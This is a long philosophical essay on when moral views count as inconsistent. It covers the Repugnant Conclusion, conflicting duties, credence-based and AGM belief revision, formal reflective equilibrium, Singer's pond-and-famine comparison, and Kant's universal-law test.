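A proof establishes that certain sentences are inconsistent. To show that a person is inconsistent, a critic also has to show that those sentences express what the person believes. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but checking the symbols doesn't show whether the person would recognize the sentences as their own views.

The proof about A and Z works only if "better" means the same thing in all four commitments. Someone might agree that A+ is better than A because it is better *for the people in A*, and that Z is better than A+ because it is *fairer*. If those are different relations, transitivity does not connect them, and the person has not contradicted themselves. Huemer tries to prevent this by specifying that "better" means better "with respect to utility", which sets aside justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue. Readers have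 to apply that restriction when judging each commitment. For example, someone who rejects Z because it would contain no great art has not yet denied that Z is better in Huemer's sense.

Some philosophers would reject the translation altogether. Huemer notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks nothing is simply good or better. On her view, things are only good in some way, such as good for a person or for a purpose, so there is no such thing as improving the world as a whole. Huemer replies that he seems to understand the question perfectly well. But if Thomson is right, people who say that A is better than Z are not making the claim the proof attributes to them.

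Translating moral conditions from ordinary words into exact terms can change them, as it does with Arrhenius's conditions. Non-Elitism in ordinary words is about someone being "slightly" better off, which the exact version replaces with two consecutive welfare levels, with nothing in between. Numbered ranges also replace phrases like "very high welfare". Arrhenius argues that the conditions remain just as plausible. That claim is worth checking for a reader who found the ordinary version compelling, because the proof uses only the exact one.

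People also hold moral views with different degrees of confidence, but the proof treats every commitment as accepted. A person's *credence* in a claim is their confidence in it, from 0 to 1, and their doubt is 1 minus their credence. If four claims cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so a consistent person's doubts about them must total at least 1. *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, an informal survey of 14 people, found median credences of 0.855, 0.90 and 0.98 in three principles much like Huemer's. The median credence in the Repugnant Conclusion was only 0.275, though just six people answered that question. Someone with exactly these credences would have doubts of 0.145, 0.10 and 0.02 about the principles and 0.275 about the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion. These doubts total 0.54, so that person would need to become less confident in at least one of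 the four claims.

These are medians from a tiny group, and perhaps no respondent had all four. But the same rule shows when an inconsistency need not be a fault. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 commitments has doubts adding up to exactly 1. They can reasonably believe each commitment while expecting about one to be false, even if a critic proves that the set is inconsistent. A person therefore has much stronger reason to revise their commitments when a proof of inconsistency needs only four of them than when it needs a hundred.

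### Conflicts of duty

Conflicting duties are not by themselves a contradiction, although critics often call a moral view inconsistent because it gives someone duties that they cannot all fulfil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* treats even the story of the borrowed weapon as a conflict between moral requirements, since Socrates does not deny that debts matter.

Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. She ought to go to the airport, she ought to go to the gym, and she cannot do both. These three claims could all be true. To derive a contradiction, a critic needs two further principles:

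1. Mary ought to go to the airport.
2. Mary ought to go to the gym.
3. Mary cannot do both.
4. If someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. (*Agglomeration*)
5. If someone ought to do something, they can do it. (*"Ought" implies "can"*)
6. So Mary ought to do both. (From 1, 2 and 4)
7. So it is not true that Mary ought to do both. (From 3 and 5)

McConnell (1978) sets out essentially this argument in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* and points out that one can escape it by giving up any of three ideas: that there are genuine dilemmas, that "ought" implies "can", or agglomeration. To show that Mary's commitments are inconsistent, a critic therefore has to show that she accepts the last two ideas, as well as mentioning her promises.

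"Mary ought not to go" is also easy to confuse with "it is not true that Mary ought to go". The second contradicts "Mary ought to go", but the first does so only if no action can be both required and forbidden. McConnell thinks it would be strange for an action to be both, but not logically contradictory.

Ruth Barcan Marcus defines rules as consistent if there is a possible world where people could obey them all in every circumstance that arises (quoted in McConnell 1988, *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*). A defence lawyer, for example, must keep her clients' secrets but also tell the court if a client lies under oath. These two rules often conflict, but they are consistent by Marcus's definition because there could be a world in which clients never commit perjury. Bernard Williams, in the 1965 paper that Beirlaen discusses, contrasts such conflicts with the case of a man who thinks that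 he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting. No change in the facts would allow this man to act on both beliefs.

McConnell replies that Marcus's definition doesn't help the lawyer, who still has to decide what to do in this world. He thinks such rules trouble people because she can't tell from them which act to choose. That is a flaw in a moral code, but it isn't inconsistency.

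The same caution applies when the duties belong to different people. McConnell imagines that Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter a doll, that the only shop in town has one left, and that neither knows about the other. Act utilitarianism requires the act with the best consequences, so if acts are judged by their foreseeable consequences, it requires each parent to buy the doll, although only one can. But the argument about Mary doesn't apply here, because agglomeration and "ought" implies "can" are about what one person ought to do, and neither parent can choose what both of them do.

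For a single person's dilemma, philosophers disagree about which of the three ideas to reject. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, sets out an argument that dilemmas exist. Guilt is appropriate only if someone ought to have acted differently, and in some hard cases it seems appropriate whatever the person does. McConnell answers that regret would be enough, since people can regret a loss without having done anything wrong, and that insisting they should feel remorse assumes they did wrong. He adds that not knowing which of two duties is stronger doesn't show that neither is. He concludes that an adequate moral theory must rule out genuine dilemmas, by which he means only conflicts that arise through no fault of the person's own. If Mary knew when she made her promises that she couldn't keep both, he doesn't rule out that she will do wrong whatever she does.

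Williams gives up agglomeration instead. He observes that people in Mary's position think they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do *both*. Beirlaen agrees about Mary but objects that we need agglomeration elsewhere. Suppose the law says that Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and that as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but that conclusion depends on combining the two duties.

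Beirlaen therefore proposes that duties combine only when the person can fulfil them together. This blocks the contradiction about Mary and keeps the conclusion about Smith, but it can have strange results if we keep the rest of the standard logic of obligation. In that logic, if Mary ought to go to the airport, then she ought to go to the airport or sing at the gym. By singing at the gym, she could fulfil this duty and also meet her other friend there, so the two duties combine. Since she cannot be in both places at seven, she can fulfil the combined duty only by singing. It would follow that she ought to sing at the gym, and the same argument would apply to anything else she could do there. Beirlaen leaves the detailed axioms for later work, and they would have to block one of these steps.

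## Which commitment to give up

McConnell and Williams give up different claims in response to the argument about Mary's two promises. The argument allows either response, so people need other grounds for choosing between them.

### How much confidence has to go

Inconsistency limits how confident a person can be in all the claims together. If *n* claims are inconsistent, at most *n* − 1 of them can be true. A consistent person's credences in the claims add up to the expected number of true claims, so they can total at most *n* − 1.

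Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in each of four inconsistent claims. These add up to 3.6 and the limit is 3, so the person has to lower the total by at least 0.6. Logic permits lowering all four credences to 0.75, two to 0.6, or one to 0.3, with the rest unchanged.

Probability theory gives a more definite answer if we know how likely the person thought it was that both claims were true. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in the principle that we ought always to do whatever saves the most lives, and 0.95 in the verdict that the surgeon in Transplant doesn't have to operate. Suppose also that they treat the claims as independent, so learning that one is true would not change their credence in the other. Their credence that both are true is then 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. When they learn that the claims can't both be true, they rule out that possibility and scale up the others until they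 total 1. The table also shows what happens if they start with a credence of only 0.7 in the verdict.

| Possibility | Verdict at 0.95: before | After | Verdict at 0.7: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are true | 0.76 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Only the principle is true | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Only the verdict is true | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Neither is true | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

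Confidence in the principle falls from 0.8 to about 0.17 if it conflicts with the firm verdict. If it conflicts with the weaker verdict, confidence in the principle falls only to about 0.55, which is still higher than the roughly 0.32 for the verdict. So the same proof should lead one person to abandon the principle and another to lean towards keeping it.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. A credence of 0.8 in the principle and 0.7 in the other claim is compatible with any credence from 0.5 to 0.7 that both are true. Across that range, the principle's final credence can fall anywhere from 0.6 to 0.33. The claim that starts ahead stays ahead, because the person subtracts the same amount from each credence before scaling up. But if the principle falls to 0.33, the most likely possibility is that both claims are false. That could be the right response for someone who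 learned both from the same teacher and now has reason to doubt the teacher.

The calculation also treats it as certain that operating would save the most lives, which some defenders of the principle deny. The principle and the verdict conflict only if it would. If the person's credence in this third claim is 0.9, and all three claims are independent, their credence in the principle falls to about 0.37 instead of 0.17.

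Strictly speaking, probability theory rules out these starting credences, because it requires a credence of 0 in any logically impossible combination, whether or not the person has noticed that it is impossible. The calculation is still a reasonable model of someone who discovers the impossibility, but it takes the starting credences as given, and people who disagree about Transplant start with different ones.

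### Entrenchment

AGM, the standard logical theory of belief change, uses no numbers. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes how a person with consistent beliefs accepts a new claim that contradicts them. The person first withdraws enough old beliefs to remove the contradiction, then adds the new claim and whatever follows.

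Which beliefs a person withdraws depends on *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how unwilling the person is to give them up. Logic requires a belief to be at least as entrenched as any belief that entails it, because nobody can consistently give up a conclusion and keep a belief that entails it. "It is just to repay this debt" must therefore be at least as entrenched as "it is always just to repay debts". But this requirement doesn't determine how to rank a principle against a verdict that *contradicts* it, which is the comparison we need. Deep entrenchment also doesn't show that a belief is true. The belief that peasants matter less than gentlemen may be among the last that Nye's aristocrat would give up.

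AGM revision always keeps the newest claim, so the result can depend on the order in which a person accepts claims. For example, two students might accept the life-saving principle and the usual verdict on Transplant for the same reasons, and both be certain that the two conflict. The student who accepts the principle first gives it up when she later accepts the verdict, while the one who accepts them in the reverse order gives up the verdict.

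Some versions of AGM let a person refuse the new claim, but then the person needs a rule for when to refuse. AGM also has to change before it applies to someone whose beliefs are already inconsistent, because it assumes that people believe everything their beliefs entail, and in ordinary logic a contradiction entails every claim. Later versions avoid this problem by working with a plain list of beliefs, but they still need a way to choose among the items on the list.

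### Dropping as few claims as possible

One might instead give up the smallest number of claims that restores consistency. This rule doesn't help with a single minimal inconsistent set, because dropping any one member is enough. It helps more when several such sets overlap. Suppose someone accepts the life-saving principle but also judges that the surgeon doesn't have to operate, that the sheriff doesn't have to frame an innocent man, and that nobody has to push the large man in Footbridge. Each verdict conflicts with the principle. The person can drop either the principle or all three verdicts, so the rule favours dropping the principle.

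Engineers who see three failures in a machine similarly suspect one broken part rather than three, which makes sense if parts break independently. But if all three verdicts come from the same aversion to killing, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence against the principle.

The count also depends on how the person writes down their beliefs. If they replace the three verdicts with one claim, that nobody ever has to kill one person to save several, then either option means dropping one claim, although their moral outlook has not changed. To apply the rule, we would have to decide which claims to count separately and whether some should count for more, and both decisions can favour one side of a moral dispute.

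### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

In reflective equilibrium, a person can revise principles to fit their other commitments, or revise those commitments to fit the principles. The commitments can include general beliefs as well as verdicts about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality".

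Critics have complained that the usual descriptions of the method are too vague to guide anyone. In response, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a calculation that a computer can carry out. A person has a set of commitments, which may be inconsistent, and a theory, which may not. The model scores the two together on three measures:

- *Account* is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
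- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how far the current commitments preserve the initial ones.

The total score is a weighted average of the three scores. In each round, the computer finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. It stops when neither changes.

In one example there are two rival principles, P and Q, and five other claims, *a* to *e*. P implies *a*, *b*, *c* and the denial of *d*, while Q implies *c*, *d*, *e* and the denial of *b*. The person starts out committed to Q, *a*, *b* and *c*. These are inconsistent, because Q rules out *b*. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the formula gives these scores for the best state built on each principle:

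| Theory | Initial commitments lost | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Q | *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

The person therefore gives up Q and adopts P, a principle they did not accept at the start. The two theories are equally simple, and the person can bring their commitments fully into line with either. The person chooses P because it requires giving up one initial commitment instead of two.

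But suppose the person was certain of Q, and *a* and *b* were passing opinions. The model would still drop Q, because it treats all initial commitments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would be straightforward to give commitments different weights. In this example, the person would keep Q if it counted more than twice as much as each of the others. But someone would then have to decide how much each commitment counts, which is the question we hoped the method would answer.

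The weights on the three measures matter too. If faithfulness gets all the weight, the model leaves the initial commitments unchanged, even if they contradict each other. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. They consider several ways to set the weights, including letting the person using the method choose them, but they recognize that the method's advice may then seem arbitrary.

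In another of their examples, the person starts with all five claims *a* to *e* and neither principle. P fits some of these claims and Q fits others, but their scores are equal, so the computer breaks the tie at random. Two people with the same commitments and standards could therefore end up with incompatible principles.

The round-by-round procedure doesn't always reach the highest-scoring state. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and 95 per cent of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. In three-quarters of those, the commitments and the theory matched completely. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. These results measure how well the procedure meets the model's own standards, not whether the surviving commitments are true, and the examples use letters that stand for no particular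 moral claim.

In a later and more cautious study, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) simulated four versions of the model under a wide range of conditions. The results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and they drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a separate model that guaranteed every individual would reach an equilibrium, but they found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of them. So even if everyone who accepted an inconsistent set revised it carefully, we should not expect them all to give up the same claim.

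### Choosing among the population commitments

Philosophers disagree about which of the four commitments about populations A, A+ and Z to reject. A has a thousand people with excellent lives. In A+, those people are slightly better off, and there are also a million people whose lives are barely worth living. Z has the same people as A+, all at one low level of welfare.

Larry Temkin has argued since 1987 that "better than" may not be transitive. On his view, the considerations that matter when we compare A with A+ may differ from those that matter when we compare A with Z. Someone could then hold that A+ is better than A, that Z is better than A+, and that A is better than Z. But if they have to choose among all three, whichever they pick, another is better. Rejecting transitivity may also not be enough to avoid the impossibility theorems in population ethics, since Arrhenius's *Population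 Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows how to prove such theorems without assuming it.

Others hold that adding people with good lives can fail to make things better, or can even make them worse. Average utilitarians think A+ is worse than A because the million new people bring the average down. *Critical-level* theorists hold that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level. Suppose that level is 5. A new life at 1 then makes the world worse by 4, so adding a million of them makes it worse by 4,000,000. This makes A+ much worse than A, and Z is no better than A either. But adding ten thousand people in agony, at −100, makes the world worse by only 1,050,000, so on this view it would be better to add them than to add a million people whose lives are worth living.

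One could also weaken a commitment instead of dropping it. Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Propsect of Extinction* sets out a version of the paradox in which the people added leave A+ "at least not worse" than A. Someone who accepts this but doesn't think that A+ is better than A or equally good, perhaps because such different populations cannot be ranked precisely, can hold that Z is better than A+ without having to conclude that Z is better than A. Parfit came to favour a response of this kind. Someone who adopts it can no longer say that A is better than Z, because transitivity would then make A better than A+, which contradicts the claim that A+ is not worse.

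Someone who thinks no number of drab lives can make up for the loss of excellent ones might instead reject non-anti-egalitarianism, because moving from A+ to Z eliminates every excellent life.

The remaining option is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Huemer, Ng and Torbjörn Tännsjö do. Ng and Tännsjö also joined 27 others, mostly philosophers and economists, in a statement titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). The 29 agreed on three claims. First, a theory of population ethics may be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. Second, the fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. Third, a theory's other properties also matter and may prove decisive.

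The statement neither endorses nor rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, and its authors disagree about why the three claims are true. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion because people find very large numbers hard to grasp, may picture themselves among the population with excellent lives, and may mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones. Others read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion, or doubt that "a life worth living" is well defined. Others note that a theory could imply the conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice.

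Zuber and colleagues also mention that average utilitarianism, which people usually think avoids the problem, has a similar implication when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a million people exist at welfare 0. Adding a thousand people at 100 would raise the average to about 0.1, while adding a million at 1.2 would raise it to 0.6. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the million lives barely worth living above adding the thousand much better ones. Someone who gave up benign addition to avoid such results has not entirely avoided them.

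The statement should carry limited weight because its signatories chose to sign it, so their number doesn't show how many specialists disagree, and because it only summarizes most of its arguments. The signatories agree that the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion should be open to revision, but not that it should be the first commitment to give up. Near the end, the statement quotes Parfit, who late in his career called his earlier reasoning a mistake because "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible."

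If Parfit meant that an implausible conclusion is no evidence at all against an argument's premises, he was wrong, because a person's credence in the denial of the conclusion counts towards the limit of *n* − 1 just as their credences in the premises do. But he was right that the denial isn't automatically the claim to keep. If someone had exactly the median credences from the informal survey about the Repugnant Conclusion, and the claims were independent, learning of the inconsistency should raise their credence in that conclusion from 0.275 to about 0.61, so that they think it more likely true than false. However, independence is doubtful here too.

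### How people restore coherence

Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell (2016), in *Deontological Coherence*, argue that in ordinary moral reasoning people tend to shift several beliefs at once until they fit together. Principles influence verdicts, and verdicts also influence principles. All the procedures above instead treat revision as something people do deliberately, one claim at a time or by a formula.

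Much of the evidence comes from legal decisions. Holyoak and Dan Simon (1999) asked students for their views on several general questions, then had them decide a libel suit that raised the same questions. A company was suing a man over a damaging message he had posted on an electronic bulletin board, and one question was whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. The students disagreed about who should win, but after deciding, their answers had moved towards whatever supported their own verdict, even where the questions were logically unrelated. Psychologists call these movements *coherence shifts*.

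Moral judgments can affect factual beliefs too. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2013) had people read essays about whether capital punishment is wrong in itself. The essays didn't discuss its practical effects, but they changed readers' beliefs about those effects. Someone who decides that the surgeon must not operate may become surer that the scandal would empty the hospitals. They would then no longer see a conflict between their verdict and the life-saving principle, despite having learned nothing new about hospitals.

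Revising several beliefs at once can be reasonable. If someone has four independent credences of 0.9 in inconsistent claims, learning that they are inconsistent should lower each credence to about 0.71. But learning *only* that some claims cannot all be true never justifies raising one's credence in any of them, whether or not they are independent. A person who drops the principle and becomes surer of the verdict has therefore either found further evidence for the verdict or made it look better supported than it is. A critic can check for such a rise in credence by asking people for their credences before and after showing them the proof.

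## Different verdicts on similar cases

A critic can also challenge a moral view by pointing to two cases that seem alike and asking why someone judges them differently. This doesn't require attacking a principle or deriving a contradiction. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar illustrate it with a story from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapses near death at a family's door. They begin to nurse him, but the mother concludes that they have to hand him over because the Nazis will murder them if they find out. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in the same situation there. She is appalled at the thought of that family surrendering him. She can find nothing that would justify treating Jan differently, and decides to protect him.

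A *relevant difference* between two cases is one that justifies different verdicts on them. If Marius had asked whether his mother would surrender *him*, she could have answered that parents have special duties to their children. His question about the family in Oslo avoids that answer, because he would be a stranger to them, as Jan was to his mother.

### Campbell and Kumar's model

Campbell and Kumar call this process *moral consistency reasoning*. In their model, quick emotional reactions supply a person's responses to the cases, and slower, deliberate thought compares them:

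1. You respond to two cases in opposed ways, meaning that your responses would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case.
2. You notice that the cases look alike, and search for a relevant difference.
3. You consider whether the difference you have found seems to matter. If it doesn't, the mismatch between your responses begins to bother you.
4. You either revise the response you find less tenable or propose another difference.
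5. If you propose another difference, you apply it to further cases. These may produce a new mismatch, and then you start again.

Kumar and May give an everyday example in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*. A friend who knows that you love dogs compares factory farming to dog fighting. You reply that dogs are intelligent, and she tells you about an equally intelligent pig. You now have to find another difference between the two practices or change your mind about one of them. You could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable, just as Marius's mother could have said that the family in Oslo should give him up. Under the model, you should keep the response you find more tenable, but that response isn't guaranteed to be correct.

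Kumar and May think that such reasoning also changes views outside seminars, for example when people learn that a friend they admire is gay and conclude that there is nothing wrong with gay strangers either. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, doubt that anyone has shown this, because the experiments that Kumar and Campbell cite all use trolley cases and the results have other plausible explanations.

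### The pond and the famine

The best-known pair of this kind comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written during the East Bengal refugee crisis. Singer argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, and he illustrates this with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Even a reader who has no opinion about the principle has to explain why you must ruin $200 worth of clothes to save the child in front of you but don't have to send $200 to save a child abroad.

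Distance is the obvious answer. Singer says he doesn't need to say much against it, arguing that any principle of impartiality forbids us to discriminate against people merely because they are far away. But impartiality allows us to treat people differently if there is a relevant difference between them, so he is assuming that distance isn't one, which Kamm denies. A better test is a case where the child is far away but you can still save them directly. Suppose a live camera shows you a child drowning in a pond on another continent, and you can drain the pond by pressing a key, which would cost you $200. Most people would presumably say you have to press it, in which case distance alone is no excuse.

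Perhaps people confuse distance with how directly they learn about a victim. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann reported in 2013 that distance stopped affecting people's judgments once the helper's information about the near and far victims was equally direct. Whether directness itself makes a moral difference then needs its own test. If a neighbour phones to say that a child is drowning in the pond behind your house, you still have to go, even though you haven't seen the child.

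Another possible difference is that millions of other people could also help the refugees. Singer imagines other people around the pond, all doing nothing, and thinks it absurd that you would then be less obliged to save the child. However, one person can save the child, while no ordinary donor could feed nine million refugees. By his figures, keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost £464 million, and the total given so far was about £65 million. Someone might argue that if everybody in similar circumstances gave £5, that would be enough, so nobody has to give more. Singer replies that this follows only if everybody else really does give £5. He agrees that other people's actual gifts matter, since nobody has to give money that is no longer needed.

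The effect of a donation is also less certain than the effect of wading into a pond. Singer answers that relief organizations have experts in famine areas who can get our help to a refugee nearly as well as we could help a neighbour ourselves. This factual claim may be false of a particular charity. We can test when uncertainty excuses not helping by changing the odds at the pond. If the child had only an even chance of surviving after you pulled them out, you should still ruin your clothes. If the chance were one in a million, you probably wouldn't have to. Uncertainty therefore matters, but anyone who cites it as a reason not to donate must also be willing to walk past a pond where the odds are equally poor.

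Repeated demands are a stronger candidate for a relevant difference. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, points out that readers imagine the pond as a very rare emergency, whereas a donor who has just saved one child can always save another. He tests whether this difference matters with the case of Unlucky Lisa. Hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and will continue until she reaches her bank. On the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child. Each rescue takes about five minutes, and any children still in the ponds when she enters the bank will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

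Lisa can save twelve children an hour, at a cost of $2,400. Singer's principle requires her to continue until she has little left beyond basic necessities, and to do the same again whenever she earns more. Timmerman thinks that on at least one day in her remaining 80 years, she is allowed to stop early enough to afford the theatre, which would make the principle false.

He adds that nobody can question people's verdicts about Lisa without also questioning their verdict about the single pond. This doesn't follow, because Lisa's case is harder to judge than the single pond. Even if we accept his verdict, it doesn't justify never giving at all, which would require saying that Lisa can walk past every pond every day. Timmerman himself is inclined to think that she must rescue a great many children, and he grants that, other things being equal, the duty to save a drowning child is no different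 from the duty to donate.

### Why this is not yet a contradiction

Someone who would save the child but won't donate has not contradicted themselves, because their verdicts are about different cases and both could be true. A critic needs two more claims to derive a contradiction:

1. You ought to spend $200 to save the child in the pond.
2. You don't have to spend $200 to save a child abroad.
3. If there is no relevant difference between two cases, the same verdict is correct for both.
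4. There is no relevant difference between these two cases.

Claim 3 expresses *universalizability*, the requirement that a person judge relevantly similar cases the same way. Few people deny it, so the dispute is usually about claim 4.

Claim 4 is the moral claim that no difference between the pond and the famine justifies different verdicts. It is hard to confirm because nobody can list all the differences, which include the child's nationality, the day of the week and whether anyone will thank you. Differences may also matter only in combination, as Kagan's objection to adding up moral factors suggests. Distance, other helpers, uncertainty and repeated demands can combine in eleven ways, and testing each factor separately leaves all of these combinations untested.

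A person who thinks there is a relevant difference has to defend only one. Popper's asymmetry therefore favours the person under criticism here. The critic is making the general claim that no difference between the cases is relevant, and a single relevant difference would refute it, just as a single black swan refutes the claim that every swan is white. Confirming a proposed difference still takes moral judgment, because it has to matter enough to justify the opposite verdict.

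Critics can make their task easier by constructing the pair of cases themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same story twice with only the names changed, which left almost nothing that could have been a relevant difference. Most pairs have more possible differences. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a study that asked 1,313 people about five pairs of cases the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants rated each case on a six-point scale, and gave different ratings to the two cases in 62 per cent of the pairs they judged. When given a chance to reconsider, participants who saw the cases side by side reduced their total inconsistency by 38 per cent on average, compared with 23 per cent for those who saw them one at a time again. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether those answers were consistent had no clear further benefit.

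Overall, participants fully resolved only 46 per cent of their mismatches. Some left a mismatch in place even after recognizing it as an inconsistency. The researchers assumed claim 4 when they called the pairs equivalent, so other participants may have seen a difference that the researchers had missed or dismissed.

People may also need someone else to point out their inconsistencies. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with samples representative of the UK population. In both, participants recognized inconsistencies in other people's judgments more often than in their own. They spent longer reviewing other people's judgments, but this explained only a small part of the gap.

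### Who has to prove what

If neither side can prove its case, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Singer in effect puts it on anyone who thinks distance matters. Timmerman divides it between the two sides. He says readers who reject the conclusion about donating should be able to say which premise they reject and why, but also that a premise with such counterintuitive implications needs a strong defence.

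There is good reason to ask people who judge similar cases differently to name a relevant difference. If they could just say that there must be one, nobody could ever criticize them for treating people unequally. Nye's aristocrat could go on beating his peasants by claiming that some unnamed difference separates them from gentlemen. The request is also more reasonable when the unexplained verdict benefits the person who holds it. Singer calls the view that numbers lessen obligation "an ideal excuse for inactivity", and most excuses for not donating also save the person money.

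But people often respond to differences they cannot name. Kumar and May argue that people who would divert a trolley but not push a man in front of one seem to be unconsciously following rules, such as a rule against using a person as a means. A person's failure to name a relevant difference when a critic asks for one is therefore weak evidence that none exists. It would also be unfair to make people revise a verdict every time they lost an argument to someone who thinks faster.

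How much a failed search for a relevant difference should count depends on how likely it was to find one if one exists. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident that the pond and the famine differ in a relevant way. You think that if they do, you have an even chance of finding the difference in an hour's thought, and that you won't mistake an irrelevant difference for a relevant one. If you find nothing, your confidence should fall to about 43 per cent. If you had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the difference in that hour, your confidence should fall only to about 57 per cent.

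To divide the work fairly, the critic should test the obvious candidate differences before making the charge. The other person should then either propose a difference and accept what it implies about further cases, or become less confident that both verdicts are right. Neither has to prove claim 4.

### Drawing a rule from the cases

Norbert Paulo accepts most of Campbell and Kumar's model but thinks it is incomplete. Once Marius's mother has decided to protect Jan, the model doesn't explain what principle, if any, she should draw from the case and apply to the next one. It also covers only problems that involve similar cases. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Both options seemed right, but the student wasn't treating like cases differently.

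Paulo's amendment borrows from the common law, in which judges decide a case by stating a rule that answers the legal question it raises. Later courts can apply that rule or *distinguish* the new case, which means narrowing the rule to exclude that case. Paulo adopts two constraints on narrowing from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition, and it must still justify the original decision.

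Suppose the pond case gives us the rule "If you can save someone's life at a small cost to yourself, you must." To let Lisa go to the theatre, we could add the condition "and you have not already given up a great deal to save others". The new rule adds a condition to the old one and still requires you to save the child in the pond, so it satisfies both constraints.

The condition "and the person is nearby" also satisfies these constraints, but it would excuse everyone from sending money abroad. Paulo recognizes that the constraints only limit the options, and he uses consistency reasoning to test the remaining rules. The child on the live camera counts against the distance condition, because the narrowed rule would not require you to press the key. To test the condition about past sacrifices, we could imagine that Lisa has spent years at the ponds and comes across one more child on her way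 to the theatre. People will probably disagree about whether she may walk past.

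## Whether consistency alone can yield moral conclusions

The mother who sheltered Jan Baalsrud started from the moral verdict that the family in Oslo should protect him. Some philosophers have hoped to show that people who act wrongly contradict themselves, whatever moral verdicts they accept about particular cases. If that worked, anyone who could check a proof could check much of ethics. Immanuel Kant, R. M. Hare and Alan Gewirth made the best-known attempts, and researchers have since rewritten Kant's and Gewirth's arguments in formal logic, partly so that a computer could check them.

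### Kant and the false promise

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who needs to borrow money. He knows he won't be able to repay it and nobody will lend him anything unless he promises to. Kant judges such a promise by the *Formula of Universal Law*, which requires us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to be a universal law. A *maxim* is the principle a person acts on, such as "When I need money, I will get it by falsely promising to repay it."

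A maxim can fail in two ways. It has a *contradiction in conception* if it couldn't work in a world where everyone acted on it. It has a *contradiction in the will* if such a world is possible but a person couldn't will it without also willing something incompatible. The false promise fails in the first way:

1. I will get money by falsely promising to repay it.
2. Suppose everyone who needs money does the same.
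3. Then nobody would believe these promises, and nobody would lend money because of them.
4. So I couldn't get money this way.
5. If I will both my maxim and the universal law, I will that false promises get me money and that they don't.

Step 3 describes a world without such loans, which is possible. *About the Groundwork* contrasts the borrower's maxim with a maxim of owning slaves: if everyone acted on that one, every slave would have to own slaves. The borrower's contradiction is between two things she wills. Philosophers call this a practical contradiction, and Christine Korsgaard is the best-known defender of reading Kant's test this way.

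The maxim would probably fail the second test too. Anyone who makes plans will sometimes need to rely on another person's word, so the borrower can't reasonably will that nobody's word be worth anything. Kant's own example of a contradiction in the will is a man who never helps others. A world where nobody helps anyone is possible, but the man can't will it, because he will need help at some point.

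### How the maxim is worded

The same act can pass or fail a consistency test depending on how we word the maxim. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If only people called John Doe did this, everyone else would go on trusting promises, and the lie would still work. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, imagines a woman called Karli who murders a rival for a job. If she describes this, truthfully, as destroying a collection of cells, her maxim may pass.

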